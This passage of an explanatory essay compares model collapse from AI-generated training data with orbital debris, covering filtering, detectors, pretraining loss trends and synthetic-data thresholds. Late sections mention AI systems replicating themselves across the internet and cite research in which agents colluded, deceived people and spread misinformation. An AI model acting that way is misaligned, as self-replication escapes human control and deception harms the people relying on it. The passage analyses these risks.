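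An experiment in *Collapse or Thrive?* suggests how much filtering can help. Kazdan and colleagues had a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model write more than 55,000 responses and mixed varying amounts of them with human data. A small amount of synthetic data lowered the error when there were 1,024 human examples or fewer, but adding synthetic data almost always raised it when human examples were plentiful. In some tests, removing all the synthetic data helped more than doubling the human data did. The responses were filtered only by length, so the result applies to otherwise unselected output. It implies that a developer who already has a lot of human text should be selective about what else to train on.

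Checking works best when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems, and an automatic checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 correct and 15 wrong ones pass, so the model's next training set is about 98% correct. The checker has added information that the model lacked, so the model can learn from its own output without copying all its mistakes. If the checker instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, as might happen with essays or historical claims, the set is only about 79% correct.

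Leading developers already rely on this principle. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) says that this method and the software built around models received most of the field's attention in 2025. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that people at AI companies say training on synthetic data is already yielding results. *Nature*'s paper on model collapse had led many people to dismiss such data, but its findings are compatible with these reports because its experiment fed model output back into training without checking it.

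However, filtering cannot restore what a model never produces. A checker that accepts any correct proof does not favour unusual ones, and people who choose the most appealing of five drafts may choose the most conventional. Filtering therefore protects much better against accumulating errors than against shrinking variety.

### Archives and the text written since

Training a model on human text does not use it up, so a developer can keep a snapshot of the web from before chatbots became common and reuse it for every later model. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a proposal to set such data aside while human text is still abundant, and reply that the leading AI companies have already collected it. If a new model turned out badly, its developer could start again from the snapshot. This protects companies that hold good copies more than it protects newcomers, who must obtain a copy or collect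 text from today's web.

Those who fear collapse can answer that an archive goes out of date. A snapshot from 2021 contains nothing about later elections, laws, scientific results, software or slang. A model must be trained on new text to stay current, and new text is mixed with AI output. The archive preserves old knowledge, including rare knowledge, but an obscure event from this year may appear in only three or four human-written documents among thousands of synthetic ones.

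One remedy is to identify and remove synthetic documents. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists this among the ways to limit collapse, but warns that synthetic data pose problems for scaling even when careful accumulation prevents a catastrophe. Detectors make mistakes, and their task becomes harder as AI writing improves, but even an imperfect one can reduce the harm. Suppose half of all new pages are synthetic, and a detector removes 90% of those along with 5% of the human pages. The synthetic share of what remains is about 9.5%. In the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, the harm depends on the square of that share, so it falls to about a twenty-eighth of what it would be without the detector.

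This calculation assumes that the synthetic pages the detector misses are as bad as those it catches. They may be better, since they resemble human writing more closely. The human pages that the detector wrongly removes are a greater worry. If these come mainly from people who write in unusual ways, the filter itself will make the corpus less varied. A developer can avoid some of this by judging pages on accuracy and usefulness rather than authorship, but then needs a reliable way to judge accuracy.

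### The record of current models

If AI text on the web were already ruining training data, newer models should be getting worse at predicting text, or should at least have stopped improving. Developers measure this ability with the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. Raschka explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

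In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published pretraining loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The models were all tested on the same text, which OpenAI had kept out of training. The evaluation group METR analysed 13 of them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to the curve its chief science officer published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

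These figures are hard to reconcile with a general decline that has already begun. The loss fell sharply at a time when the web presumably held more AI text than ever, after a long flat stretch before 2026 that might have looked like such a decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of both the flat stretch and the fall: OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once.

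The seven-fold figure is less certain than the direction of the curve. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its method of dividing text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

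A falling loss also does not measure how much better the models would have been with cleaner data. More computing power and better methods can outweigh damage from a polluted corpus, and a developer's filters may have kept most of the pollution out. Separating these effects would require training two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes recent AI text.

Another limitation is that the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Code follows strict rules and programmers can test it by running it, so it is among the kinds of text that AI output is least likely to spoil. A model could get better at predicting code every year while getting worse at minor languages, local history or unusual styles of writing.

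## Which parts of the debris model carry over to AI

For the analogy to hold, an AI cascade has to match orbital debris in four ways: what people add to the stock, whether the stock has a threshold, whether it keeps growing after people stop adding to it, and what removes it.

| In orbit | Nearest counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Publication of AI text | Good: people decide on both and can stop |
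| Critical density | The point at which people and AI together amplify errors | Good in form, but a model's condition rather than a measurement |
| Collisions that make fragments | Programs that copy themselves | Good for such programs; stored text has no counterpart |
| Atmospheric drag | None | Nothing clears AI text while sparing human text |
| Retrieval of old satellites | Filtering of training data | Partial: a filter cleans one developer's copy, not the web |

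### How much AI text people add

Radar can count the large objects in orbit, but there is no register of AI text, so researchers have to use detectors to estimate its share. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated the share on websites published between 2022 and 2025. They sampled pages from the index of the Internet Archive, a library that stores dated copies of web pages, aiming for 10,000 a month and taking no more than one from any host. They kept the longest paragraph from the earliest copy of each page and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English. A commercial detector, Pangram v3, then classified the text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human.

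The first two categories together rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to roughly 35% of new websites by mid-2025. That figure includes human writing with some AI help, and it gives an obscure blog the same weight as a newspaper. It also covers only new sites, whereas a training corpus contains many older pages and has usually been filtered.

Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram after testing four detectors on texts of different lengths, formats, languages and origins. It made no errors on passages longer than 50 words, though the length test used only 20 AI and 20 human samples for each length range. It missed text from the two oldest OpenAI models in the test, but this matters little because few members of the public used them. Its accuracy on human writing that an AI has edited is a bigger uncertainty, because the tests compared AI passages with human ones, which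 are easier to tell apart.

The team also tested whether six feared harms rose and fell with the AI share from month to month. Pages were more alike in meaning and more positive in tone in months when the AI share was higher. The researchers found no significant link between the AI share and factual errors, missing links to outside sources, padding or uniformity of style, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed about style leaned towards believing that individual styles were disappearing.

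Monthly correlations are weak evidence in both directions. Any two quantities that rise over the same three years will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The direct comparison is more convincing, with AI pages on average 33% more similar to one another than other pages were and scoring about twice as high for positive sentiment. The negative findings are less certain. With about 33 monthly points, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to count as significant, so a weaker but real one could be missed. For factual errors, 50 people each checked claims from five articles. That is fewer than eight articles a month, too few to rule out a modest increase.

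Of the six harms, the narrowing of meaning matters most for later models, because a filter that checks facts wouldn't catch it. But the study measures what is being added to the stock of text, much as a count of launches measures what is being added to orbit. It doesn't show that AI text already in the stock leads to more AI text.

### Ratios of real to synthetic data

In the research on model collapse, the obvious candidates for a critical density are ratios of synthetic to real data. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a fixed set of real data plus a fresh batch of the model's own output. If λ is the size of that batch relative to the real data, they proved that retraining is stable when:

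λ (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model training could produce. L measures how much that distance disturbs training, and α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from its best settings. "Stable" means that a model that starts close to the best one moves back towards it. If the best model is perfect, ε is zero and the condition allows one synthetic example for every two real ones, with fewer allowed for a less capable model.

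The proof also limits how much of an initial error survives each round. With ε at zero, the limit is λ/(1 − λ), which is a third of the error when λ is 0.25, two thirds when it is 0.4, and the whole error when it is 0.5. A limit below one guarantees that the error shrinks, much as breakups dwindle when G, the number of further breakups that one satellite breakup causes, is below one. But unlike a G above one, a limit above one doesn't imply growth, only that the guarantee no longer holds. For example, when the mean of a bell curve is estimated from unlimited samples, each new estimate is an average of the true mean and the old estimate, with weights of 1 and λ. The share of the error that survives is therefore λ/(1 + λ), which is below one for any finite λ, so the error always shrinks. Bertrand and colleagues say that their condition is sufficient and that nobody has shown a similar one to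 be necessary.

Their image experiments gave no single threshold either. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, stayed stable on a standard set of small everyday images even when there were as many synthetic images as real ones. On a set of faces, it was stable only when there were fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports stability when 90% of each round's data is new, real data.

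He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, looked for the best mixture instead of the limit of safety. In their setup, developers collect n new real examples in each round, discard the old ones, and add m examples from the previous model. They give the real data a weight w and the synthetic data the remaining 1 − w. For the mean of a bell curve with variance σ², the expected squared error settles at:

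(σ²/n) × [w² + (1 − w)² n/m] / (2w − w²)

The two terms in square brackets come from the random noise in the real and the synthetic samples. The denominator reflects inheritance: a fraction (1 − w)² of the previous model's squared error survives each round, and 1 − (1 − w)² equals 2w − w². With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on real data | Long-run error, relative to using only the newest real data |
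|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.32 |
| 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 1 |

The best weight on the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. Synthetic data help here because the previous model retains information from real data that the developers have thrown away. If synthetic examples outnumber real ones by ten to one, the best weight on the real data falls to 0.27. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same 0.618 for a kind of regression that fits its training data exactly. In all the settings that paper covers, the best weight on the real data is at least half.

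He and colleagues also found a true threshold. The error in the estimated variance grows without limit if w, the weight given to real data, is at or below 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), where m is the number of synthetic examples per round. This is close to 1/m, so the threshold is about 1% with 100 synthetic examples a round and about a millionth with a million. It has the form of a critical density, but a developer who uses any noticeable amount of new real data is far above it.

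The literature offers a limit on the share of synthetic data, an optimal share and, in *Strong Model Collapse*, no safe share. The results don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Bertrand and colleagues ask whether retraining returns to a good model. He and colleagues ask which mixture gives the smallest error when real data are scarce and synthetic data are noisy but right on average. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether endless data would remove the error entirely when the synthetic part is systematically wrong, and find that any fixed share of such data prevents this. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation can end in collapse even though its error stays bounded.

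The 35% figure for new websites is just above one third, the synthetic share that corresponds to λ = 1/2, but this does not show that the web has crossed a threshold. Bertrand and colleagues' condition applies to a model trained on its own unfiltered output, whereas many models and human editors contribute to the web. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of training data changes.

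### A network that amplifies errors

The closest formal match to critical density is in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*. Its model tracks e, the average distortion in what people believe, and q, the distortion in AI output. In each period:

next e = (1 − δ) [α(1 − μ) e + μ(1 − κ) q]

next q = γq + (1 − γ) e

People take a share μ of their information from AI. The factor α (unrelated to the α in the retraining condition) describes how much errors grow or shrink as people pass them on. Verification and forgetting remove a share δ, and regulators filter out a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches anyone. New AI models learn from a mixture of earlier data, with share γ, and current social content. Distortion feeds on itself if:

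(1 − δ) [α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] > 1

The share γ does not appear in the condition. As long as some current content enters training, keeping more of the earlier data changes the speed of the process but not whether distortion grows.

The structure resembles Kessler and Anz-Meador's model more than the toy equation. In their model, the threshold is a number of intact satellites. In the AI case, the habits of people and platforms determine whether errors multiply, and the number of errors has no effect. A sudden surge of AI errors would therefore not cause runaway growth in a stable network unless it also changed people's habits.

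Oddly, the condition implies that adding AI can make the network more stable. Suppose that people exaggerate errors by 10% when they pass them on, so α is 1.1, and that checking removes 15%, so δ is 0.15. Without AI, the left-hand side is 0.935, and errors die out. If people now take 30% of their information from unfiltered AI, it falls to 0.91, because the model multiplies errors by α when they come from other people but not when they come from AI. With δ fixed, the condition can hold only if α(1 − δ) is greater than 1, which means that human sharing would amplify errors without any AI. The paper argues that heavier reliance on AI calls for stronger filtering even where human sharing alone is stable, but its formula requires no filtering in that case.

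The paper later adds the missing step, in which AI weakens verification. People choose to check less when AI output is common and distorted, because checking then takes longer or helps less reliably. If δ falls from 15% to 5% in the example, the left-hand side rises to 1.02 and errors grow. Filtering out 6% of the AI's distortion would be enough to stop that growth. The argument for a runaway therefore depends on how much less people check when they rely on AI, an amount the paper assumes rather than measures. The equations are also approximations for small distortions, so they can't show how far errors would grow.

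### If all additions stopped today

If all launches stopped today, collisions in the most crowded orbits would probably keep adding debris for a long time. The stock of AI text would stop growing as soon as publication stopped, because stored pages don't generate new ones. In the toy equation, AI text therefore has a launch term, L, but no collision term, kD².

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three language models, from American, Chinese and French companies, shared a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, which the researchers added to the pool. After 60 rounds, about 90% of the posts were synthetic, and the three models gave nearly identical answers. A measure of the distance between their answers had fallen from over 20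 to about 5. The experiment shows that models can lose variety through what they read, without retraining. But the pool grew only because the researchers prompted the models for three new posts each round, and it would have stopped growing when they stopped.

Much posting on the real web is automatic. A script can write and publish pages every day without anyone making a new decision, so the web could keep growing for a while after people stopped acting. But a fixed number of scripts adds pages at a steady rate, and only while someone pays for the computers. The scripts would have to create more scripts for the number of pages to grow as debris does.

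Self-replicating programs make copies that can make further copies, so they fit the orbital model better than polluted text does. An outbreak grows if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before someone deletes it. This average plays the same role as G in the orbital model. Vulnerable computers correspond to intact satellites, since an outbreak slows as it runs out of them.

Computer worms have spread in this way for decades, but ordinary worms are not AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities of AI, and says that a system able to write better code might also write code to replicate itself. Such a system might find new ways into computers as people closed the old ones, which would give it new machines to infect. The fictional trading program in the short story about two parallel disasters goes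 further and copies itself through the internet.

The debris model may also apply to cascades among AI agents, which are systems that make and carry out decisions without human intervention. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical one in July 2028. A fault at a major internet provider leads companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, demand for electricity jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Trading agents then throw the stock markets into chaos. The harm comes from the agents' interaction, although each agent does what its owner intended.

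The essay says that these events are fictional, but it also cites a Cooperative AI Foundation survey of research in which agents colluded, deceived people and spread misinformation. These studies are better evidence for the individual steps of a cascade than for its scale.

The imagined cascade is faster and shorter than Kessler syndrome. It takes days, and it ends when authorities close the markets and engineers repair the systems. The essay compares it to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse. Some of the damage is permanent, since hundreds of people die, but the cascade stops once people switch off the agents that drive it. However, hospitals, utilities and banks may depend on those agents, so switching them off could also do harm.

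### Removal and repair

Drag clears low orbits without anyone finding the debris or paying for its removal. Web pages also disappear as sites close, but this does not reliably lower the synthetic share because human-written pages disappear too. Cleaning a corpus is more like retrieving dead satellites, because someone has to identify each target. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detection method, observes that earlier studies describe how collapse happens but give no method for telling whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated.

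Labels that distinguish synthetic data from real data are useful even to a developer who wants to keep the synthetic data. In He and colleagues' bell-curve example with ten synthetic numbers for every real one, pooling all the data without labels gives nearly twice the error of the best weighting of real and synthetic data.

In one respect, cleaning data is much easier than cleaning an orbit. All operators share the same orbital bands, so a fragment endangers everyone until it comes down. A developer can copy the web, filter the copy and train on it while the polluted pages stay online. It doesn't need other companies to cooperate, although a public clean-up would help those that can't afford their own. Replicating programs are harder to clear up than debris in one way, because unlike a satellite that has burned up, they can return if a single copy is missed.

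Developers can also go back to a saved model or an archived corpus, whereas orbit has no backup. But He and colleagues point out that privacy rules may prevent companies from reusing old data, and cite a Californian law that lets users limit how long platforms keep their personal information. They calculate that if developers keep all their real data for 100 rounds, the squared error falls to about 1% of its level after one round. If developers discard the old data and mix new real and synthetic examples equally, the error falls only to 62%, even with the best constant weighting of the two. Changing the weighting over time can make up much of the difference, provided each round includes enough synthetic data, because the models preserve part of what the deleted data contained.

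If people ask a chatbot about a software fault instead of posting the question on a public forum, later readers and later models lose the discussion that would have followed, and no archive can restore it. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* cites empirical work by Burtch and colleagues (2024) as showing that AI reduces participation in online knowledge communities. A fall in participation doesn't by itself prove that knowledge has been lost, since the missing posts may have repeated old answers, and the chatbot's owner may hold a private record. But where a post would have recorded something new, such as a local event or an unusual fault, withdrawing the chatbot later would not recover that information. The loss is irreversible in the same sense as debris that stays in orbit after launches stop, though it stops growing once people start posting again.

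The evidence on skills is more theoretical. The same paper cites a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) in which AI agents crowd out people's efforts to learn and so slow the growth of collective knowledge. Grey and Segerie call growing human dependence on AI for mental tasks "enfeeblement" and treat it as a risk to society. People can relearn a skill while teachers or good instructions remain, so the loss becomes hard to reverse only if a whole generation of practitioners has no successors.

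Trust could also be slow to return. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that people who cannot tell AI text from human writing may start to doubt everything they read online. Their survey supports this indirectly. Among respondents who took a side, 88% of those who seldom used AI believed in the harms they were asked about, compared with 76% of regular users. But the survey measured beliefs only once, so it can't show whether trust has fallen or would recover if the AI text went away.
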